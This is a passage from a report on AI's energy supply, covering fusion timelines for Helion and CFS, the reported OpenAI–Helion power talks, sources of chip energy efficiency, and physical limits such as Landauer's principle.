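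CFS raised another $1 billion in July 2026, bringing its total to $4 billion, more than twice Helion's (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The round was the largest for any fusion company since CFS's own in 2021 and followed the $863 million CFS raised in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

### The reported talks between OpenAI and Helion

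In March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to buy electricity from Helion. The deal would initially guarantee OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's production. The talks centred on 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. Power Magazine's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy* gave the same quantities, citing its own sources.

If the share and the quantities are both right, Helion would need a very large number of machines. The 2035 column assumes that OpenAI's share stays at 12.5%, but the reports do not say whether it will.

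| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's electricity | 5 GW | 50 GW |
| Helion's total output at a 12.5% share | 40 GW | 400 GW |
| Machines of 50 MW | 800 | 8,000 |

Forty gigawatts is nearly six times the capacity of Grand Coulee Dam, the largest American hydroelectric plant, and three-quarters of the average power that all AI-focused data centres would use in 2030, based on the IEA's figures. If Orion started at the end of 2028, Helion would have to finish about 33 machines a month for the next two years to reach that total.

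Helion is building a capacitor factory that could supply more than one plant, but its Orion plant alone needs about 2,500 capacitor units. Eight hundred such plants, supplying 40 GW in total, would need about 2 million units. At an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt, they would cost $80 billion, more than 50 times what Helion has raised.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* calculates that supplying OpenAI's 5 GW alone would take 100 machines. Helion expects its first machine to reach full power in 2029 or 2030, so supplying that much by 2030 is not credible. The quantities make more sense as options on future output than as a delivery forecast.

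No signed deal between OpenAI and Helion was public by early December 2026. In March, Helion said it had announced no new customers beyond Microsoft and Nucor, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Helion had not yet chosen a site. Altman left Helion's board that month and took no part in the negotiations, according to Axios's source. He still owns a large stake in Helion while running OpenAI, so a contract could benefit him personally even if Helion never delivered the electricity.

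### Why commercial plants could take longer

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is confident that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. Cowley expects such plants to need about ten years of testing and puts a commercial reactor around the middle of the century. The companies leave much less time for testing:

| Goal | Earlier target | Latest target |
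|---|---|---|
| Helion: net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | goal dropped |
| Helion: Orion | electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | initial operations in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
| CFS: net fusion energy from SPARC | 2025 | 2027 |
| CFS: ARC on the grid | early 2030s | early 2030s |

SPARC's date has moved by two years while ARC's has stayed the same, so CFS will have less time to apply what it learns.

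A power plant has to run for most of the year, and no fusion machine has come close. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps in bursts of no more than 20 seconds. A pulsed plant like Helion's Orion doesn't need a long-lasting plasma, but it must repeat its pulses reliably. If each pulse gave a surplus of 5 MJ, Orion would need ten pulses a second, or more than 300 million a year, to deliver 50 MW.

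Heat and neutrons will also damage the parts around the plasma, and the neutrons will make them radioactive. Mohamed Abdou, an emeritus engineering professor at UCLA, warns that a failure inside the chamber could shut a plant down for months of repairs. Engineers cannot fully test materials for these conditions until a machine produces intense fusion for long periods. They will learn a good deal from SPARC about building and running a tokamak, but much less about years of continuous use.

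Tritium supply is a particular problem for CFS. A plant that released 1 GW of fusion heat all year would burn about 56 kg of tritium, while physicists usually estimate the world's civilian stock at only a few tens of kilograms. ARC will therefore have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it. Researchers have demonstrated this only in laboratories. CFS plans to test its method at a new UK Atomic Energy Authority facility. Helion's long-term fuel would mostly avoid this problem, but the company would have to produce enough helium-3 instead.

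Cost may limit fusion even if the machines work. In *Nuclear energy: Fusion power unlikely to become competitive* (Nature Energy, 2026), Tang, Noll and colleagues expect magnetic and laser designs to have low experience rates, meaning that their cost would fall by only a small percentage each time total installed capacity doubled. Large, complicated plants built one at a time usually have low rates, whereas factory-made solar panels have a high one. Helion's plan to mass-produce small machines is partly an attempt to get a higher rate.

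High prices would matter less to the first AI customers than to ordinary utilities. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so Google could afford expensive power from ARC. But such a company could also buy gas turbines or batteries, which will be available sooner.

### How much power fusion could add

Fusion can add at most 50 MW before 2030, and only if Orion reaches full power on the earliest date Helion now gives. At a PUE of 1.2, that would support 42 MW of IT power, less than half of what Epoch AI expects at the Narvik site. The full 50 MW would cover about 0.1% of the growth in AI electricity demand that the IEA's figures imply between 2025 and 2030. Fusion will most likely add close to nothing by then, because Helion's physics is disputed and the company has missed earlier target dates.

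Orion and ARC could supply 450 MW between them in the early 2030s if both companies succeeded on schedule. Microsoft and Google have contracts for 250 MW of that, while Nucor's planned plant would serve a steelmaker. The New Carlisle data centre alone needs about 1.2 GW with cooling. The first plants of a new type tend to stop often for repairs, and at half of full output ARC would average 200 MW. CFS has the better evidence of the two companies, but a delay of several years would be unsurprising because its plant depends on an unfinished prototype and an untested fuel system.

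Later growth depends on how quickly companies can copy a working plant. If ARC opens in 2033 with 400 MW and fusion capacity then doubles every two years, total fusion capacity would pass 6 GW in 2041 and reach 30 GW, the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025, around 2045. That would be very fast growth for large power plants. On Cowley's timetable, the first commercial reactor would not open until about 2050.

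## How chips do more computation per joule

Hydropower and fusion together will probably add no more than a few gigawatts for AI by 2030. Chips that do more computation per joule help with any power source, because they let a site do more computation even when its grid connection cannot grow. Counting only the chip's own power use, an H100 does up to 1.4 trillion FP16 FLOP per joule. Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, does up to 2.2 trillion in the same format and about 19 trillion with 4-bit numbers.

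### Where a chip uses energy

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, which charges and discharges the tiny wires between them. Lecture slides from UC Riverside give the power this takes:

**switching power ∝ switches per cycle × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency × number of transistors**

Capacitance measures how much charge the transistors and wires hold at a given voltage, and it falls as they shrink. Voltage has a larger effect because the energy of each switch depends on the square of the voltage. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 volts cuts that energy by about half.

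Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. According to the slides, leakage is the largest use of power in the most advanced chips, but this is unlikely for a busy AI chip. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) put the energy of one FP16 FLOP on an H100 at 0.52 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). At the chip's peak speed, arithmetic would then use about 510 of its 700 watts, leaving less than 200 for leakage and everything else.

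Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, gives typical energies for an older generation of chips with 45-nanometre features.

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 pJ |
| Multiply two FP16 numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit (FP32) numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit | 5 pJ |
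| Read 32 bits from a larger memory elsewhere on the chip | 50 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 pJ |

Fetching a number from a separate memory chip therefore took about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Distance explains much of the difference, since a longer wire holds more charge. Moving data within a chip also takes more energy than computing with it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ for an FP16 operation and 0.6 pJ for sending one bit across a chip. Sending a 16-bit number takes 9.6 pJ, or 64 times as much as the operation.

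Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic but do little to reduce the energy needed to move data over the wires to memory, so the gap between the two has widened. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares chips with 45- and 7-nanometre features. The energy of an FP32 operation fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, while the energy to read 64 bits from ordinary memory stayed at about 1,300 pJ.

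AI chips use a more efficient type of memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but reading from it still takes a lot of energy. Vartziotis and colleagues use 11.68 pJ per bit for the H100, so fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, as much energy as 360 FLOP. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new inference chip, gives only 3.44 pJ per bit for a recent version of HBM. The higher figure probably covers more of the data's path through the processor. Even at the lower figure, fetching a weight takes as much energy as about 100 FLOP.

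### What has made chips more efficient

Dally estimates how much each kind of improvement contributed to a thousandfold rise in inference speed from Nvidia's 2012 chips to the H100. The last column gives each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so equal multiples get equal shares.

| Source of improvement | Gain in speed | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% |
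| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 10% |

These are gains in speed. FLOP per joule rose less, because chips also came to draw more power. The sparsity gain is mainly theoretical. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that programmers have largely ignored the feature because it forces half the values to zero and makes models less accurate.

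For decades, voltage fell as transistors shrank, so each generation could switch faster without using more power per unit of area. That pattern, called Dennard scaling, has ended. Designers can still lower the voltage of a given chip, but it then runs more slowly. Dally describes an experimental Nvidia chip that works at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. Each switch uses about 80% less energy at the lowest voltage than at the highest, but the clock slows from 1,760 to 152 MHz, so an operator would need almost 12 times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. That is rarely worthwhile, because hardware costs far more than electricity.

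Running a chip somewhat below full power can increase its computation per joule. According to Chu and colleagues, owners of Nvidia's Rubin chips can set their maximum power in software, and Nvidia offers defaults of 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less. Several AI developers and cloud companies already run their chips below full power, partly because they are short of electricity. Limiting power also works in scientific computing, as Ding, Antepara and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*.

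**Circuits for matrix multiplication.** An ordinary processor fetches and decodes an instruction for every small calculation. According to Dally's figures, this overhead uses about 30 pJ, compared with 1.5 pJ for an FP16 multiplication and addition, so overhead accounts for 95% of the energy. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead but uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, which reduces the overhead's share to about 21%.

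Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also reduce data movement. Their multipliers form a grid called a systolic array, and each passes numbers directly to its neighbours. In a grid 128 multipliers wide, the chip can read a number once and use it 128 times. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) reports that Google has kept this design since 2017 and enlarged the grids to 256 by 256.

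Chips can do more computation per joule by using shorter number formats. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy it uses grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 15 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit ones. Shorter formats save less energy when moving numbers, because that energy falls only in proportion to the number's length.

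The difficulty with using fewer bits is keeping enough accuracy. Some of a floating-point number's bits set its scale and the rest set its precision. Google's 16-bit format, BF16, has a wider range but less precision than standard FP16, because Google found that range mattered more in neural networks. Chips usually run both at the same speed, so the comparisons below treat them as one format. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so chips give each small group of numbers its own scale factor. Dally reports that scaling groups of 16 to 64 numbers this way added 0.8% to the experimental chip's energy use.

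Reading data takes less energy when the memory is closer to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor, in the same package. *Data Gravity* gives 250–450 pJ for reading 64 bits from HBM, a third to a fifth of the energy for ordinary memory. Memory on the processor itself uses even less energy but takes up space that could hold arithmetic circuits. *Assessing Tenstorrent's RISC-V MatMul Acceleration Capabilities* (2025) tested a chip that keeps data beside each of its small processors. The chip reached 1.56 trillion BF16 FLOP per joule when the matrices fitted in that local memory. On other tests at full precision, it was less efficient than Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

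*RPU* proposes smaller memory stacks that would use 1.45 pJ per bit, less than half as much as current HBM. They would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte. The estimate comes from a model of the design rather than a working device.

**Denser racks with faster links.** Sending a bit from one chip to another takes 1–10 pJ, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Packing 72 chips into one rack keeps the wires short and lets the chips exchange data faster, so they spend less time waiting. Less waiting raises utilisation rather than peak efficiency, and Dally's breakdown does not include this gain.

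**Liquid cooling.** Dense racks need liquid cooling, which also replaces some of the fans inside a server. An air-cooled H100 server draws 1.82 times the power of its AI chips, compared with 1.53 times for Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200. The same server power can therefore supply 19% more power to the chips, though fans account for only part of this gain. Nvidia says Rubin racks can take in water at 45°C. In most climates, outdoor air can cool water to that temperature without a chiller, but the best sites already have such a low PUE that they have little left to save.

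### The 40% trend

The FLOP per joule of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The estimate covers FP16 arithmetic on the chips' matrix circuits. The most efficient chips at the time were Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, and the H100, at 1.4 trillion. Epoch still gave the 40% figure in 2026.

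The trend depends on the number format used. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 43 AI chips using FP32 without matrix circuits and found that efficiency rose by 26% a year, doubling only every three years. The calculation divides a chip's peak speed by its rated power. Neither figure is measured on real workloads, so the trend describes the efficiency that chips are designed to reach, which may differ from what operators achieve.

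As a separate check, Jouppi and colleagues report that peak FLOP per watt rose 29-fold between Google's TPU v2 of 2017 and its Ironwood chip of 2025. This compares 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one. With 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) on both, the gain is about 14.7-fold, or 40% a year. Progress was uneven. Efficiency rose by only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 chips, and most of the later gain came with Ironwood.

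### Current chips compared

The table gives peak efficiency in trillions of FLOP per joule, without sparsity. The first number in each cell is for the chip alone, and the second is for the whole server.

| Chip | Rated power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 / 0.8 | 2.8 / 1.6 | none |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 1,200 W | 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.2 / 2.7 | 8.3 / 5.4 |
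| Nvidia Rubin (2026), lower setting | 1,800 W | 2.2 / 1.5 | 9.7 / 6.4 | 19.4 / 12.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026), higher setting | 2,300 W | 1.7 / 1.1 | 7.6 / 5.0 | 15.2 / 9.9 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 600–960 W | 2.4–3.8 / 1.6–2.5 | 4.8–7.7 / 3.1–5.0 | none |
| Meta MTIA (2024) | not given | 2.1 / not given | not given | not given |

Several entries depend on assumptions. The GB200's 1,200 watts is the middle of the range that Chu and colleagues give for its generation. The server figures for Rubin and Ironwood assume the GB200's ratio of server power to chip power. Rubin probably cannot sustain its full speed at 1,800 watts, so its true efficiency at that setting is between the values in the two rows.

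Ironwood's power draw is the least certain. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 600 watts per chip. Jouppi and colleagues give no wattage, but their comparison implies 3.4 times as much power per chip as the TPU v2. If the TPU v2 drew about 280 watts, Ironwood would draw about 960.

The FP16 efficiency of Nvidia's chips rose by a factor of only 1.6 from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin's lower setting about four years later, or 12% a year. FP8 efficiency rose by a factor of 3.4, or 36% a year. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to Nvidia's decision to double the width of Rubin's matrix circuits for FP8 and FP4 but not for 16-bit numbers, because it expects most AI work to move to the shorter formats. A developer still using 16-bit numbers would therefore gain much less efficiency from a new chip than the 40% trend suggests.

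Nvidia also advertises 50 quadrillion FP4 FLOP/s for Rubin, compared with the 35 quadrillion used for the table. The higher figure relies on hardware that skips zeros as it finds them, so the gain depends on how many zeros the data contain. Unlike the older form of sparsity, this method does not force any values to zero, so it should not reduce accuracy. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers still doubt it will work well in practice.

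### A site example: Narvik

Epoch AI projects that the Narvik site will have 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW of IT power, or about 350 watts each. An actual H100 accounts for roughly 1.4 kW of IT power, so the site would do about four times as much computation per joule as one built with H100s.

The projected speed, 5.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is exactly the speed of 30,000 Rubin chips in FP8. Microsoft ordered that many, although Nscale (2026) expects to deliver them in 2027.

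No part of the fourfold gain comes from comparing 16-bit work on one chip with 8-bit work on the other. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by FP8 speed, so both sides of the comparison use 8-bit numbers. Formats still matter, because Rubin's designers favoured FP8. The gain breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| More FP16 computation per joule of chip power | 1.6× |
| Extra FP8 speed, beyond the H100's ratio of FP8 to FP16 | 2.2× |
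| Less power for the rest of the server | 1.2× |
| **Total** | **4.1×** |

If Narvik's users worked in FP16, the same 30,000 chips would equal only about 121,000 H100s. Each H100 equivalent would account for 760 watts, and computation per joule would be 1.9 times that of the H100. A developer who moved from FP16 on H100s to FP8 on Rubin would get about eight times as much computation per joule, because switching to FP8 doubles the H100's efficiency and moving to Rubin then multiplies it by about four.

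### Peak and achieved efficiency

Real workloads do far fewer FLOP per joule than these peaks. Training on Nvidia's own clusters averaged about 20% utilisation, and a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of power.

About two-thirds of the gain in peak efficiency from Google's 2023 chip, TPU v5p, to Ironwood appeared in real workloads. Jouppi and colleagues report that peak FLOP per watt rose 5.6-fold, while the emissions from electricity for each FLOP that Google's workloads actually used fell by a factor of 3.7.

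The emissions figures also allow a rough estimate of achieved efficiency:

**achieved FLOP per joule = emissions per joule of electricity ÷ emissions per FLOP**

Without credit for clean-energy purchases, Ironwood's electricity causes 195 grams of emissions per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At an illustrative 400 grams per kWh, Ironwood performs about 0.57 trillion FLOP per joule, or 11–18% of the server's FP8 peak in the table. The same calculation gives 0.16 trillion for the TPU v5p. Cooling and work done in 16-bit formats may explain some of the shortfall from peak.

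Ritchie cites 2025 company figures of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text request and about 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT request. If the Gemini reply took 10¹⁴ FLOP, Ostrovsky's figure for a typical reply, Google achieved about 0.12 trillion FLOP per joule.

### Why inference depends on batching

A model processes the whole prompt at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for many tokens, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. The model then generates its reply one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for each token, so memory speed usually becomes the limit.

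Operators reduce the cost of writing replies by batching, which means generating tokens for many users together. The chip then fetches each weight once for the whole batch:

**energy per weight per token = 2 × energy per FLOP + energy to fetch the weight ÷ batch size**

The table applies this to a model with 100 billion active 16-bit weights, using the H100 energies from Vartziotis and colleagues.

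| Users in the batch | Energy per token | Share spent fetching weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 J | 99% |
| 10 | 2.0 J | 95% |
| 100 | 0.29 J | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 J | 15% |

Efficiency differs about 150-fold between the first and last rows, even though the chip and model are the same. In their own estimates, Vartziotis and colleagues assume 6 FLOP per weight per token, the usual figure for training. Inference needs 2, so the table uses that figure with their energy coefficients.

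Operators cannot enlarge batches indefinitely, because larger ones make each user wait longer and the chip must store and reread separate working data for every conversation. The energy this takes grows with the length of the conversation, and batching doesn't spread it across users. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that long inputs therefore shift energy use back towards memory. This especially affects agents, which process long inputs. Batching also saves less energy in models that use only some of their weights for each token, because each weight serves only part of the batch.

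Newer chips need larger batches to reach their peak speed. In FP8, an H100 can do about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Each 8-bit weight needs 2 FLOP per token, so the arithmetic units stay busy only if a batch has at least about 300 tokens. Rubin, which has 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, needs about 460 tokens. In a 2023 study, Epoch found the same trend over a longer period, with arithmetic speed doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every four.

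Nvidia says Rubin generates up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. At its lower power setting, Rubin has only 2.3 times the GB200's FP4 speed per watt and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth per watt. Most of the claimed gain must therefore come from faster links, software or the choice of test. Nvidia's comparison uses one model with long inputs, and Nvidia says the results may change, so it is weak evidence for a tenfold gain across ordinary workloads.

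### Training in four-bit formats

Training needs more precision than inference because it changes the weights by very small amounts. If a format can represent 1.0 and 1.5 but nothing between them, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1.0 has no effect, however often the trainer repeats it. Chips therefore multiply numbers in a short format but add up the results in a longer one. Google's TPU v2 multiplied in BF16 and added in FP32. Developers also usually keep a more precise copy of the weights and apply the updates to that copy.

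Most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, as far as Epoch knows. The best-known public test of 4-bit training is Nvidia's 2025 paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, which reports that a model with 12 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, reached accuracy comparable to 8-bit (FP8) training. Nvidia kept some sensitive layers in higher precision and rounded some numbers up or down at random, so that small changes survived on average.

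That run took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what a recent frontier run used. It is good evidence that 4-bit training can work over trillions of tokens, but problems could still appear in larger models. Rubin's peak speed in FP4 is twice its peak in FP8, but if 15% of the arithmetic stayed in FP8, training would run at most 1.7 times as fast as in FP8 alone.

Shorter number formats cannot keep providing gains this large, because three halvings have already taken them from 32 bits to 4, and two more would leave a single bit.

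## Physical limits to computation per joule

Chip designers cannot keep halving the number of bits used for each number, so later gains will have to come mostly from using less energy to switch transistors and send signals along wires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that conventional chips could eventually do about 200 times as much computation per joule as the H100. At the recent pace of improvement, about 40% a year, reaching that limit would take about 16 years.

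### Landauer's principle

Erasing information releases heat, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. A bit that could be either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. This lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, so the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. The surroundings receive it as heat:

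**minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Ordinary logic routinely erases bits. An AND gate turns two bits into one, and three of the four possible inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that an 8-bit operation must erase about 10 bits, because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out. That would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, three million times Rubin's peak in FP8.

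Transistors cannot work reliably that close to the minimum. An energy barrier keeps a transistor in its state, and random thermal motion occasionally carries electrons over it. The chance of this in one clock cycle is very roughly e^(−barrier ÷ kT), which is one in two for a barrier of kT ln 2. With a barrier of 60 kT, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83 GHz clock would make an error about every nine days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would make one every eight seconds.

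*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum for reliable logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues list 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules per gate for real logic, at least 240 times that minimum.

### How the model works

The estimate covers CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips. Ho and colleagues add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

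**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

They give each quantity a range of values that an ideal future chip might reach, for operations on 4-bit numbers:

| Quantity | Assumed range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | earlier studies of reliable switching |
| Switches per operation | 30–3,000 | a simple multiplier, plus overhead |
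| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20–200 picofarads | today's value is 200 |
| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nanometres | about 240 on recent chips |
| Wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 | at least one per switch |
| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | about 0.7 today |

The estimate of the number of switches starts from a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. The lower figure of 30 assumes that about 10% of them switch in each cycle, which is typical for a chip. The upper figure allows ten times as many transistors for control circuits and assumes that they all switch. The H100's 16-bit circuits seem to have about this tenfold overhead.

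Wire length depends on how closely designers can pack transistors. On recent chips, each transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistors. The researchers keep that ratio and assume the spacing could shrink to between 2.5 and 38 nanometres.

In theory, a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts. Ho and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the difference between "on" and "off" would be so small that correcting errors would cancel the energy savings. Leakage also matters more at lower voltages. Earlier studies of multipliers and other circuits found that total energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts.

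The researchers calculate leakage separately and exclude it from their estimate. At their central limit, a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 0.2 watts for switching and wires. At the lowest leakage that other researchers think possible, 80 billion transistors would leak less than 0.00003 watts in total.

At the midpoint of every range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which together allow 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is about half that, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because the researchers drew values at random from the ranges many times and averaged the results. In many draws, either switching or the wires used a lot of energy, and that part made up most of the total.

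The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between 9 × 10¹⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. The number of switches and wires contributes most to this uncertainty because it spans a factor of 100 and affects both halves of the formula.

### Comparing the limit with real chips

The H100 cannot compute with 4-bit numbers, so Ho and colleagues converted their limit to FP16. They assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, as it does in a simple multiplier. Sixteen bits is four times as many as four, so an FP16 operation would take 16 times the energy:

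4.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 16 = 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule

That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Newer chips, such as Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell Ultra, support FP4, so they can be compared without conversion. The table's figures are based on peak speeds without sparsity and include only the chip's power.

| Chip and format | Trillion operations per joule | Gain needed to reach the central limit |
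|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 | 207× |
| Rubin at 1,800 watts, FP16 | 2.2 | 132× |
| Blackwell Ultra, FP4 | 10.7 | 440× |
| Rubin at 1,800 watts, FP4 | 19.4 | 242× |
| Rubin at 2,300 watts, FP4 | 15.2 | 309× |

Although Rubin is four years newer than the H100, it appears further from the limit in FP4 than the H100 was in FP16. This is because the conversion implies that an H100 with FP4 circuits would have done 16 times as many operations per joule as in FP16, or about 23 trillion, which is more than Rubin achieves. By Nvidia's specifications, Rubin's FP4 speed is only 8.75 times its FP16 speed.

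Real chips gain less from shorter number formats because only the multipliers' energy use falls with the square of the bit width, while data movement and control circuits save less. The FP4 comparison is therefore the better guide to how much efficiency can still improve.

Forecasts that reuse the limit also need to state the number format. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the world's computation at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year by multiplying about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule by 1% of the Earth's energy budget. That cap is for 4-bit arithmetic, and the same reasoning gives a cap 16 times lower for 16-bit arithmetic.

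### When conventional chips would reach the limit

The time needed follows from the remaining gain and the annual rate of improvement:

**years = ln(remaining gain) ÷ ln(1 + annual improvement)**

At 40% a year, a 200-fold gain takes ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Chips would reach the limit in about 2038 if growth is counted from the H100's launch in 2022, or in about 2042 if it is counted from Rubin in 2026, with a 242-fold gain still to come in FP4.

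Slower trends are also plausible. Ho and colleagues cite research in which efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, or 29% a year. Smaller transistors alone would bring much slower progress. In June 2026 IBM presented a "sub-1 nanometre" manufacturing process (the name refers to a generation of technology, not the size of the transistors). It was up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's "2-nanometre" chip of 2021, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). That is about 11% a year.

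| Annual improvement | Low limit (48× Rubin) | Central limit (242×) | High limit (1,200×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| 29% | 15 years | 21 years | 28 years |
| 11% | 37 years | 52 years | 67 years |

The low and high limits are one standard deviation from the central estimate. The date of reaching the limit depends more on the pace of improvement than on the limit's exact value. A fivefold error in the limit changes the date by about five years at 40% growth, whereas a fall in growth from 40% to 11% delays it by 36 years.

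The 40% trend will be hard to sustain. The table below shows how much each change would reduce the energy needed to charge wires. It compares the middle of the model's ranges with the industry's 2022 roadmap, as Ho and colleagues describe it.

| Change since about 2022 | Middle of the model's ranges | Industry roadmap to 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower voltage | 8× | 1.4× |
| Shorter wires | 5× | 1.3× |
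| Less capacitance per metre | 3× | no change |
| **All three** | **about 130×** | **1.7×** |

Capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. If the roadmap is right, designers will have to get nearly all further gains from changing how they arrange circuits, memory and data movement. Such changes have produced much of the recent progress, but they cannot replace lower voltages and shorter wires indefinitely. Efficiency growth will probably slow, perhaps during the 2030s, well before chips reach the physical limit.

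### Memory and other doubtful assumptions

The model's most generous assumption is that it counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, which are much shorter than the path to a separate memory chip. At the 3.44 picojoules per bit that *RPU* gives for recent high-bandwidth memory, fetching a 4-bit weight takes about 14 picojoules. At the central limit, a chip could do 65,000 operations with that energy. A language model uses each weight in two operations per token, so an operator would have to process about 32,000 tokens together before arithmetic used as much energy as fetching weights.

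Chips near the limit would therefore save little energy in ordinary inference unless memory improved enormously too. Training would benefit more, because it can process many more tokens each time it reads a weight.

The assumed energy per switch may also be too low. If 100 kT is the true minimum for reliable logic, most of the assumed range is unattainable. Using 100 kT instead of the middle of the range lowers the mid-range result by about 40%, but at 40% annual growth this makes the date only a year and a half earlier.

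*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much nearer limit of around 100 femtojoules per operation, or 10¹³ operations per joule. This cannot be a general limit for AI chips, since Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency is already nearly twice as high. It might apply to operations on numbers with more bits.

The model's limit applies only to digital chips that discard information, represent it with electric charge and keep memory separate from logic. Researchers are trying to get past this limit by changing each of these features.

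### Reversible computing

A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so Landauer's minimum does not apply to it. Its larger practical benefit is recovering the energy used to charge its wires and transistors, which an ordinary chip turns into heat at every switch. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a design tool for circuits that return this charge to the power supply, and explains that they must undo their computation to do so.

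The circuit must also raise and lower its voltages gradually, an approach called adiabatic computing. Energy per operation then falls roughly in proportion as the circuit slows down. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that this could suit AI, because developers can divide the work among many slower chips.

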